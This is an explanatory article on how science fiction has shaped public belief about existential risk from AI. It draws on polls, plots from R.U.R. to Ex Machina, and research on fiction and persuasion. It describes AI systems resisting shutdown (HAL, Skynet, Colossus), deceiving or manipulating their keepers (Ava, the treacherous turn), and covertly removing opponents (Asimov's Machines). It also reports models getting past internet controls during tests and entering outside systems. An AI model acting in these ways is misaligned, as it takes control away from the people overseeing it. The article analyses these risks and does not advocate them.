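# Science fiction and public thinking about existential risk from machines

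## What does it mean to say that fiction shapes views of AI risk?

Stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers are older than the electronic computer. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921 and introduced the word "robot", factory-made workers kill every human being but one. Novels, films and comics have returned to the idea ever since. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press article (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), reported that the risk of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) evading human control, "once the stuff of science fiction", was becoming a more pressing concern. The stories may have made people more receptive to this concern, but that claim is vague until one specifies what the danger is, which belief a story changed, and what would count as evidence that the story changed it.

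### The danger

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many stories of machine rule fit this definition even though humanity survives in them, because people remain permanently subject to the machines. A war that killed a hundred million people would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes the research problem as getting AI systems to act in line with human values and intentions, even as the systems grow more advanced and autonomous. Misalignment can be minor. If a company rewards a telephone program for short calls and the program learns to hang up on customers, it is misaligned but endangers nobody's life.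 The existential worry is about misalignment in a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

A machine can be dangerous without hating anyone. Suppose a government instructs a superintelligence to bring the number of reported crimes down to zero. Better policing would lower the number, but so would cutting the telephone lines to police stations or confining everybody at home. A system that ranks its plans by the number alone has no reason to prefer better policing. Officials who saw where this was leading would try to switch the system off, and people would then report crimes again, so a plan that includes stopping the officials scores better than one that does not. Each step follows from the goal and the system's skill at reaching it, and requires neither anger nor a wish to rule.

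One can dispute the premises, chiefly that developers would build a system with so crude an aim and would fail to notice until it was strong enough to resist them. Still, a machine with the wrong goal is a different danger from a machine that hates people, and it calls for different precautions. People who fear hatred will watch for hostility and may be reassured by a polite and useful machine. But a machine with the wrong goal could also be polite and useful, so people who fear that will ask how the developers checked what it aims at and whether they can still correct it.

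People could also use an obedient system to cause a catastrophe, without any misalignment. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

### What people say they believe

Between 23 and 27 October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely each of five predictions about AI was to "come true at some point in the future". One was "AI will destroy humanity". Twenty per cent thought it very likely and 34% somewhat likely (53% in total, because of rounding), while 47% thought it unlikely. The results include no "not sure" answers, although 13% had answered "not sure" to the previous question, on whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative.

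Other answers in the same poll are a reason not to rely too heavily on the 53% figure. Each of the five predictions was rated likely by a majority of respondents. Sixty-one per cent expected that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. At least nearly a quarter of the sample must have accepted both, though the two are hard to reconcile. Only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least one respondent in twenty thought AI likely to destroy humanity without expecting its effect to be mostly bad. Some people seem to answer "likely" to whatever prediction they are shown. Priming, in which an idea brought to mind just before a question influences the answer, may also have played a part if respondents saw the items in the published order, where destruction comes straight after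 loss of control.

The political news outlet *Politico* used a scale of risk in its September 2026 poll. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% of the 2,064 adults questioned by the polling firm Public First from 13 to 15 September saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity (17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a further 22% saw a very small risk or none. The fieldwork came days after a researcher publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic, and after Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. SmarterArticles concludes that belief "rose on cue". The poll results are not enough to establish that, because people who see a moderate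 risk may think extinction is far from likely. Counting only "almost certain" and "significant" gives 37%, lower than the Yahoo/YouGov figure of the year before.

Pollsters have described the fear in other ways too. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. Quinnipiac asked about concern, as did YouGov in a 2023 survey of 20,810 adults. In a separate survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI.

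| Poll | What respondents judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| *Politico*, September 2026, from SmarterArticles | How great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026, from Jain | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
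| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, separate survey | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |

Someone who gives AI a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity could truthfully answer "not very likely" to Yahoo/YouGov, "moderate" to *Politico* and "very concerned" to Quinnipiac. Much of the gap between 27% and 73% may therefore come from differences between the questions, though perhaps not all of it. Jain's 27% and Yahoo/YouGov's 53% both concern likelihood, and the sample (registered voters against all adults), the date, and the wording ("go extinct" against "destroy") may each contribute to the difference. People can also be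 concerned about many dangers at once. In 2023 at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did, and when YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people choose up to three of the most likely causes, 55% chose nuclear war.

Comparisons over time are safer when the same pollster returns to the same subject. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this concern rises from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changes, from 45% to 44%. Both groups could watch the same famous films, and those films are old, so they are a poor explanation for a recent change in only one group.

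Opinion about the speed of AI development depends less on how the question is worded. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports results on pace and government priorities, not extinction, from the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar 63% for "too quickly" in February, even though 16% of respondents said they were not sure.

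Support for a halt is much less firm. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove safety. When *Politico* asked respondents to choose between pausing and carrying on, 48% chose to pause. Quinnipiac offered four courses of action, and 30% of respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that the public wants to slow development but not stop it. Many people who would otherwise back a pause seem to choose a middle course when a poll offers one.

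Support for oversight in general holds up better. It persisted when AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested it under several framings (ways of presenting the same subject that make one aspect, such as risk or benefit, stand out) and mostly set each option against its strongest objection.

### Four things a story might change

A story might make people aware that a danger exists, or give them an idea of how it would happen. It might also change how likely they think the danger is, or what they want governments to do about it.

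Fiction's most plausible effect is to make people aware of AI risk, but this effect is hard to observe today because so few people are unaware of the idea. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% had seen none of several films about AI, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Most people who see a new film about a machine uprising will already know the idea.

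Fiction can change how people imagine an AI catastrophe without changing how likely they think it is. A viewer who had no particular picture of one may leave the cinema imagining armed robots in the streets, yet think it no more likely than before. Or she may have imagined a hostile machine and now imagine an obedient one controlled by a tyrant, again without changing her estimate of the odds.

How likely people think something is and how bad they think it would be are separate judgements. Brauner and colleagues had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rate short scenarios, drawn at random from a set of 71, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely and less risky than the public did. A story that persuaded its audience to expect very capable machines would therefore not necessarily make them afraid.

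The loosest connection is between people's estimates of the risk and their political views. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not give AI that priority. Puck (2026) found that 4% named AI as their first or second issue that July. In the *Politico* poll, 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 44% wanted a pause; among Kamala Harris's voters, the shares were 70% and 58%. A film that makes doom look certain could even raise viewers' estimates of the danger while reducing their interest in laws against it.

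### Three kinds of evidence

In a hypothetical film, *The Harbour*, an AI system that runs a port starves a city while following its instructions to the letter. A researcher wants to know whether the film makes people think an AI catastrophe is more likely.

A researcher could ask people leaving a film about AI whether it changed their minds. If 60% said yes, their self-reports would be good evidence of what viewers remember and how they explain their own opinions. They would be weak evidence that the film caused the change, because nobody can observe what those viewers would have thought had they stayed at home. Kelley and colleagues cite a real survey in which 58% said they get information about AI from movies, television and social media. That figure combines fiction with everything else on those media, and people do not believe all the information they get.

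Or she could survey 1,000 people, asking whether they have seen *The Harbour* and how likely they think a catastrophe is on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who have seen it average 6.0 and the rest 5.0. This difference is a survey association. The film may have caused it, but people who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film, or people who follow technology news may be more likely both to see it and to worry. She can adjust the comparison for influences such as news reading or age, but only if she measured them.

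In a randomised experiment, she recruits 400 people and assigns them by chance to watch either *The Harbour* or a film of the same length about a rescue at sea. This makes the two groups alike on average in age, news habits, prior worry and anything she didn't ask about. If the groups then average 5.4 and 5.0, and the gap is larger than chance would readily produce, she can attribute it to the film.

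Whether 0.4 of a point is a lot depends on how widely answers vary. The usual measure of this is the standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, for example, respondents in Nigeria had a mean age of 31 and an SD of 9.0 years, while those in the United States had a mean age of 44 and an SD of 17.5 years. Nine years is a full SD in the Nigerian sample and about half of one in the American sample. Dividing by the SD also lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

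If answers about catastrophe have an SD of 2 points, the experimental effect of *The Harbour* is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2 SD, and the survey gap is 0.5 SD. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If answers are normally distributed, an effect of 0.2 SD puts the average viewer of *The Harbour* above about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. On a question like Yahoo/YouGov's, the same shift across the whole public would raise 53% to about 61%, which would not seem small in a news report. But with 200 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.2 SD either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.4 SD. Halving that margin would take four times as many people.

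Experiments of this sort are also limited because they usually record opinions within minutes of a single viewing, among people who did not choose the film and have mostly seen others like it. Cultivation theory holds that long exposure to a medium or genre makes its picture of the world seem true. If so, one more film will add little to the effect of decades of earlier films, and the experiment will miss most of that effect. A survey of lifelong viewing habits might detect it, but the results would also reflect the reasons some people watch so much science fiction.

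## How have stories imagined machines destroying or ruling humanity?

If decades of novels and films have taught people what to expect of AI, the lesson should depend on what goes wrong in the stories. In some, machines hate their makers. In others, they carry out their orders to the letter, and in one of the earliest, the machine breaks down. Researchers who worry about AI also argue about how a machine might come to act against people and why people might fail to stop it. Sorting the stories by cause makes it possible to compare them with the researchers' arguments.

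### Machines that outgrow their makers

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, published an article, "Darwin among the Machines", in a Christchurch newspaper. He expanded it two years later as "The Mechanical Creation", and he explains in the preface to his 1872 novel *Erewhon* that the book grew partly out of this work. The narrator reaches a remote country where the magistrates confiscate his watch and put it in a museum of broken machinery. Centuries earlier a scholar had persuaded the inhabitants that machines were evolving faster than animals ever had. After a civil war they destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

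The scholar answers several objections. Machines have little consciousness now, but so do molluscs, and humans descended from simple animals. Machines need people to reproduce, but red clover needs bumblebees, and nobody denies that clover reproduces. People could not simply stop building machines, because they already depend on them to live, and each improvement rewards whoever adopts it. The argument does not require machines to have a plan or ill will. Sci Phi Journal traces the name of the "Butlerian Jihad" in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) to Butler. The jihad is a 93-year crusade against thinking machines that ends in a religious ban on making them.

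The best-known research argument about machines overtaking people appeared in the same year as *Dune*. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

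Whether machines designing better machines would cause explosive progress depends on how hard each step is. Suppose the first machine needs two years to design its successor, and each successor needs half as long as the one before. All the later generations would then arrive within 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. But if improvements become harder to find as fast as the machines get better at finding them, every generation takes two years and progress is steady.

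Butler and Good both conclude that people end up far behind machines, but by different processes. In *Erewhon*, human inventors and buyers drive the development, and competition among them explains why nobody stops it. Good removes the human designers, which could make the process much faster. Neither account shows that the machines would harm people. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, quotes a 1993 prediction by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years and that, shortly after, "the human era will be ended". Good wrote more cautiously that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A story about catastrophe has to explain why the machine is not docile.

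### Workers who revolt

In *R.U.R.*, Čapek has the robots turn on humanity because they have become too much like people. They are made of artificial flesh, not metal, and an island factory sells them by the thousand as cheap labour. Governments buy them as soldiers. Human births fall across the world as people are no longer needed. Helena, the wife of the factory's general manager, pities the robots and persuades one of its scientists to make some of them more human. According to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, one of these altered robots then issues a manifesto ordering the others to "exterminate the human race", adding "Work must not cease!" Helena burns the formula for making robots, hoping to stop the collapse. She does not know that the manager meant to trade it for the lives of everyone in the factory.

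In the synopsis published with Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the robots spare Alquist, the company's builder, because he works with his hands. The physicist would have been more useful to them, since their bodies are wearing out and Alquist cannot reconstruct the formula for making robots. The play ends with Alquist sending two robots who are in love into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

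The revolt in Čapek's play depends on human motives. The unaltered robots have no wish to rule anyone, and the leaders of the revolt resent their masters much as ill-treated workers might. Čapek's audience in 1921 presumably had such workers in mind. The play's account is quite different from anything in the research literature on how an AI system would come to act against people.

Čapek's robots win because, by the time they revolt, people have handed them nearly all the work and most of the weapons. One of the company's directors defends it by saying that public demand, not the management, set the rate of production. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over those roles, that need weakens, and ordinary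 people may lose their influence without any revolt. Čapek's falling birth rate and robot armies fit this argument well, but the robots' manifesto adds a deliberate enemy, which the argument does not require.

### Dependence and unwanted care

E. M. Forster had already imagined a machine disaster without a villain in "The Machine Stops" (1909). Nearly everyone lives alone in an underground cell, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation by screen. People tend it with what Forster calls "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". Each knows one small part, and no one understands the whole. When the Machine starts to fail, the inhabitants complain to a committee and learn to put up with bad music and foul air. Then the Machine stops altogether and they die. A few outcasts survive on the surface. If they rebuild, the disaster is not an existential catastrophe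 as researchers define one, although it kills almost everybody.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the danger is that people lose their skills, which could happen even if the Machine were not intelligent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cites Forster on this point in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book otherwise about machines that pursue the wrong goals.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is the classic story of machines given the wrong goal. Sleek black robots called humanoids arrive in an American town under a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They do the housework perfectly, but they also stop people from driving, using sharp tools or playing rough sports. They count unhappiness as harm too, and remove it with drugs or brain surgery. Sledge, the inventor who wrote the directive, had put the controls beyond human reach so that nobody could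 use the humanoids for war. When he tries to destroy them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up contented. The hero, Underhill, tells them he is happy so that they won't operate on him too, and is left with nothing to do.

Researchers call this goal misspecification. Like the order to reduce reported crime, Sledge's directive leaves out things its author cares about. Suppose driving across town carries a one-in-a-million risk of death and staying at home carries none. A person weighs the risk against the trip's pleasure and usefulness and usually goes. A machine that counts only harm must forbid the trip, however small the risk and however great the benefit. Making the machine cleverer does not help, because it will only find more risks to remove.

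Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, uses the everyday example of an instruction to reach the airport as quickly as possible. A human driver knows without being told not to steal a car or cut through a playground. Rojas cites Russell's view that the danger comes from giving great capability to a machine whose makers cannot fully or accurately state what people want.

Williamson's plot matches this argument more closely than any other story of its period, even in its ending, where Sledge fails to defeat the machines. The main difference is how the machine gets its goal. Sledge wrote the goal as a sentence, whereas today's developers mostly train a system by rewarding behaviour they approve of, and the goal it learns may not correspond to any sentence they could have checked.

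In Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus* (2025), a virus decoded from an alien signal joins almost all of humanity into one contented mind. The joined people give the few who are immune whatever they ask for, even a live hand grenade, which Williamson's humanoids would have withheld. Meanwhile, they look for a way to absorb them. The plot has no AI, but The Gospel Coalition reads the series as a commentary on AI because its smiling servants never refuse.

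### Asimov's Three Laws

Isaac Asimov was tired of robots that turned on their makers, and in the 1940s he wrote a series of stories in which engineers had tried to rule that out. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, connect his Three Laws of Robotics with this fear of the artificial monster, sometimes called the Frankenstein complex. In order of priority, the laws are:

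1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, except where that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Most of Asimov's stories about the laws show them going wrong, which people who cite the laws as a safety proposal tend to overlook. In "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. The order was casual, so the Second Law pulls Speedy only weakly towards the pool. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law, which pushes it back from danger near the pool. Suppose the order pulls with a constant strength of 2 and the danger pushes with a strength of 10 divided by the distance in kilometres. The two balance at 5 kilometres, where Speedy circles, neither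 obeying nor returning, while the engineers' protection against the heat runs down. One of the engineers finally walks into danger so that the First Law overrides the other two laws.

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots at a research station keep dragging scientists away from brief, harmless doses of radiation, so the managers order some robots built without the clause that forbids letting a human come to harm through inaction. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin realizes that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. The robot would not consider dropping the weight harmful, because it could still catch it, and failing to catch it would no longer break any rule.

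The story closest to the subject of machine rule is Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Four great computers, the Machines, manage the world economy, and officials notice small errors in the Machines' instructions. Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. Because of them, certain people who belong to a movement opposed to the Machines lose their positions. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole. They have concluded that losing them would harm humanity, so they gently protect themselves. Calvin thinks this is wonderful, the politician listening to her finds it horrible, and Asimov doesn't settle which of them is right.

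In Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, robots obey the Three Laws and people lose control anyway. Osawa and colleagues rightly call the laws a narrative device, and note that most of the stories concern behaviour nobody could predict from the laws alone. But the laws' failures are still instructive for people writing real rules, because each comes from a word ("harm", "inaction", "human being") that seemed clear until a machine had to apply it.

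Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, tried a modern version with many more rules. They had a language model recall scenes from science fiction and write over 13,000 rules that would have prevented the bad decisions in them. To assemble one list of 128 rules, the model rejected 579 candidates as ethically faulty and 1,446 as overlapping with others. One rule, derived from *R.U.R.*, forbade a robot to start violence against people "unless in immediate self-defense". A machine that regarded being switched off as an attack could start a war under that rule, and two of the most famous machines in cinema do kill to avoid being disconnected.

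### Conflicting instructions

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft. It reports a fault in an antenna unit, but the two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips through the window. HAL then kills one of them outside the ship, cuts off life support to three colleagues in hibernation, and refuses to let the last astronaut, Dave Bowman, back in. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL.

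Kubrick leaves HAL's original error largely unexplained, but Rojas points out that an early screenplay by Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke explained it. HAL's makers had designed it to report accurately, and its superiors had ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew. Mission Control concludes that its "truth programming and the instructions to lie" were incompatible. The crew's deaths would end this conflict because HAL would no longer have anyone to lie to.

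That shows how two orders that are each reasonable can be terrible in combination. The killing also illustrates resistance to shutdown, because HAL, like the system told to reduce reported crime, cannot finish its task if someone switches it off. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any task gives a sufficiently capable system this reason to resist, even if its makers gave it no survival instinct. HAL gives Bowman roughly the same reason when it says the mission is too important for him to jeopardise.

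*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically that a machine's incentive to let people switch it off depends on how sure it is that its plan is right. Suppose a machine thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the people it serves. Acting at once has an expected value of 0, the same as switching itself off. Waiting for a person who knows which it is, and who stops the plan only when it is bad, has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the machine does better to leave the switch in human hands. If the machine is instead certain that the plan is worth +10, acting is worth 10, while deferring to someone who wrongly stops a good plan one time in ten is worth only 9. The machine then has a reason to disable the switch. On this analysis, HAL's boast that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake is alarming because a machine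 that sure of itself could have a reason to resist being switched off.

HAL can be read as a more human character. HAL says it is afraid while Bowman disconnects it, and some viewers attribute the murders to panic or wounded pride. Unusually, the plot works on either reading.

### Defence computers that take control

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American government gives a computer sole command of its nuclear missiles. The designers seal it off so that neither an enemy nor a panicking president can interfere. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus later catches technicians secretly trying to disarm the warheads, and announces that it will abolish war and that people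 will obey it.

Colossus is what its builders asked for, a machine that prevents war and that nobody can switch off. The novel combines a misspecified goal with resistance to shutdown, and it ends in an existential catastrophe that leaves most people alive. Its weakest part, compared with the research arguments, is that Colossus likes to command. It gives speeches and wants its designer's respect.

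In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future says only that Skynet, a defence network, saw all people as a threat and decided on extermination in a microsecond. The 1991 sequel gives a more interesting explanation. As Rojas retells it, Skynet becomes self-aware, its frightened operators try to shut it down, and it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the counterattack will kill the people trying to destroy it. This matches Omohundro's argument, except that the argument does not require the machine to be self-aware.

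University of Adelaide's *The rise of the machines* (2023) connects films such as *The Terminator* with Asimov's Third Law, which requires robots to protect themselves. Asimov put that law last, but Skynet behaves as if it came first. The research argument is more troubling than either ordering, because a machine with no such law could still protect itself as a means to its other ends.

After the missiles, Skynet no longer resembles a superintelligence, which would have little reason to begin a war that people could win. Skynet fights a ground war for decades with metal skeletons and flying gunships, loses to human guerrillas, and then sends an assassin back in time, who also fails. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine with hostile aims would behave well while it was weak and strike only when nobody could stop it, which he called a "treacherous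 turn". A film that followed this account would have no battle. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* quotes a campaigner's complaint that audiences have come to picture AI with a "Machiavellian soul", though a Machiavellian machine would be more patient than Skynet.

Recent films have kept to the pattern. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI program called the Entity moves towards nuclear war by seizing one country's arsenal after another, but Tom Cruise's character traps it before the war begins. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* finds the Entity a dull villain with nothing but a master plan. This may be partly why writers give their machines resentment or vanity, since a system that merely optimises something is hard for actors to play against. Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026)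 returns to time travel, with a man from the future who recruits the customers of a Los Angeles diner to stop a rogue AI. *Mercy* (2026) shows machine rule on a smaller scale, with an AI judge that gives a detective ninety minutes to prove he did not murder his wife.

### Manipulating a keeper

Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) takes place almost entirely in one building and involves no machine army. Nathan, the head of a technology company, invites a young programmer, Caleb, to his remote house to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious. Ava seems to fall in love with Caleb and, during power cuts when Nathan supposedly cannot listen, warns him not to trust Nathan. Caleb agrees to help Ava escape. Nathan then reveals that he was really testing whether Ava could use Caleb to get out, and that Ava has passed. But Caleb has already reprogrammed the locks. Ava kills Nathan with another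 robot's help, leaves Caleb locked in the house, and walks away into a crowd.

Years before Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*, researchers were discussing "boxing", which means confining an AI system and letting it do no more than talk. They worried that it might still talk its way out. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky twice played the confined machine in typed conversations, and both times he persuaded the person playing the guard to release it. He never published the conversations, so they show that persuasion can succeed but reveal little about how. Garland's film depicts one method, in which the machine Ava shows its evaluator the behaviour he hopes to see and hides its aims until the door is open.

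The plot of *Ex Machina* requires Ava to want freedom, and the film makes this wish seem human by having her dream of standing at a busy crossing and watching people. But a machine with almost any goal would have reason to leave the house, so the plot depends less on humanlike desires than the plot of *R.U.R.* does. Garland shows no harm beyond the house, and several more things would have to happen before one escaped robot became a threat to humanity.

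Rojas describes a recent escape in which OpenAI's models got round the controls that kept them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, then entered the systems of outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI named persistence as a contributing factor. Some agents gave up on tasks they apparently could not solve, while others, using more reasoning effort, tried riskier and riskier methods. The models got past technical barriers rather than charming human keepers, and their motive, so far as they had one, was to finish the test.

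Drew Hancock's film *Companion* (2025) reverses the roles in *Ex Machina*. A man alters the settings of his robot girlfriend so that she will kill someone for him, and she spends the rest of the film trying to escape him. The film is about people misusing an obedient machine. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to compare that danger with autonomous AI, more chose misuse.

### Counting the machines

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works, some of them non-fiction, which gives a broader view of the tradition than a few famous plots can. It identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life free of work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then have no use for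 one another. Finally, they hope for power over others but fear that the machines will rise up.

Each hope turns into its paired fear when people lose control of the machines. Colossus is a clear example of the last pair, because its builders want power over their enemies and lose power over the machine. Forster's story of people living in underground cells combines the second and third pairs. Only the fear of an uprising is about machines attacking people, so a survey question about AI destroying humanity leaves out the other three fears. This classification shows the range of the stories but not how common each kind is.

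Osawa and colleagues worked with seven specialists from the Japanese association of science fiction writers to choose 115 artificial beings from works published between 1912 and 2019. Two raters scored each being on qualities such as friendliness, consciousness, learning and connection to a network. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to group beings with similar scores into four clusters.

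| Cluster | Number | Of these, 1996–2019 | Mean friendliness (0 to 1) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (humanlike characters) | 46 | 7 | 0.84 | Atom in *Astro Boy* |
| Buddy (conscious vehicles and equipment) | 26 | 5 | 0.56 | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure (networked systems) | 25 | 11 | 0.82 | Skynet |
| Machine (simple automatic devices) | 18 | 6 | 0.58 | Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

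The mean friendliness score, weighted by cluster size, is about 0.73. Skynet shares its cluster with systems that are mostly friendly to people. HAL's cluster has the lowest friendliness score, although the differences between clusters were not statistically significant. Networked systems make up 11 of the 29 most recent examples, compared with 14 of the 74 from 1946 to 1995.

These figures describe works that the specialists chose for variety, influence and originality. Ninety-three of the 115 first appeared in novels and only seven in films, and all but a few come from Japan or the United States. Osawa and colleagues date the whole infrastructure cluster to 1970 and after. Forster's Machine (1909) and Colossus (1966) both seem to belong in it, so the date probably reflects which works the specialists picked.

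Films look more hostile. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, ran the synopses of 113 films, 565 pages of text, through software that groups passages by the words they share. They named the largest of the six groups "antagonist". It holds 27.07% of the classified text and draws heavily on the *Terminator* series. "Support", in which machines help people and *Star Wars* predominates, has 22.11%. These percentages are shares of text, not of films. The words that mark the antagonist group include "grab", "door", "shoot" and "truck", which suggests the software was largely picking out chase scenes. *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *2001* fall in the smallest group, "institution" (8.28%), with words such as "president", "military" and "computer", so the antagonist group leaves out dangerous machines such as HAL and Colossus.

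The choice of films also matters. *Threat, liberation and relationship* (Kurpicz-Briki, 2024) mentions that a search for "artificial intelligence" on the film database IMDb returned 735 titles in 2020, several times the number that Peiro and colleagues analysed from the same site. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) examined only nine films, each with at least 200,000 IMDb votes, and linked the live-action dystopias among them to pessimism about technology. Nine films can't represent all of cinema, but a sample of the most popular is arguably a better guide to what audiences have seen.

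In the broadest survey, Stat Significant trained a model to identify AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries and classify them as friends or foes. AI appears in nearly 15% of mainstream films of this decade. It is villainous in about half of the films that feature it, a share that has hardly changed in seventy years. Not every villain wants to destroy humanity, so the article's joke that AI has a 50% chance of seeking our annihilation overstates the finding. Big Picture Film Club's *From Villains to Allies* suggests that films make AI villainous because plots need conflict.

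The share of villains can stay steady while the characters themselves change. Paula Murphy found that machine characters have developed since the 1950s from monstrous outsiders into complex beings capable of love and self-sacrifice, according to Pintér (2026), *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI. In *Terminator 2* (1991), for example, there are Terminators on both sides.

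Sermanet and colleagues asked how often fictional machines do what people would want. Their collection covers 824 works, including 95 scientific books, and human judges labelled answers to 51 questions drawn from it. The machines' decisions agreed with the judges' 21.2% of the time. Low agreement is to be expected, because the questions come from moments when a machine faces a critical choice, which is where writers put their disasters. The study also used a language model that worked from its memory of each story rather than from the text. Its version of *The Terminator* has Skynet launch the missiles as a logical step to preserve life on the planet, and omits the attempt to switch Skynet off.

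## How can an invented story change what people believe?

Viewers of *The Terminator* know that Skynet is fictional, but the film may still change what they expect of real machines. Psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen. Some researchers have tested these proposals with stories about robots and AI, but most of the evidence comes from stories about other subjects, such as crime, illness and prejudice.

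### Absorption

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story so deep that a reader's attention, feelings and mental images all centre on its events. The psychologist Richard Gerrig compared it to travel, because readers leave their own world, lose touch with some of what they know there, and come back slightly changed. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) developed a 15-item questionnaire to measure absorption and tested whether absorbed readers come to share the beliefs a story implies.

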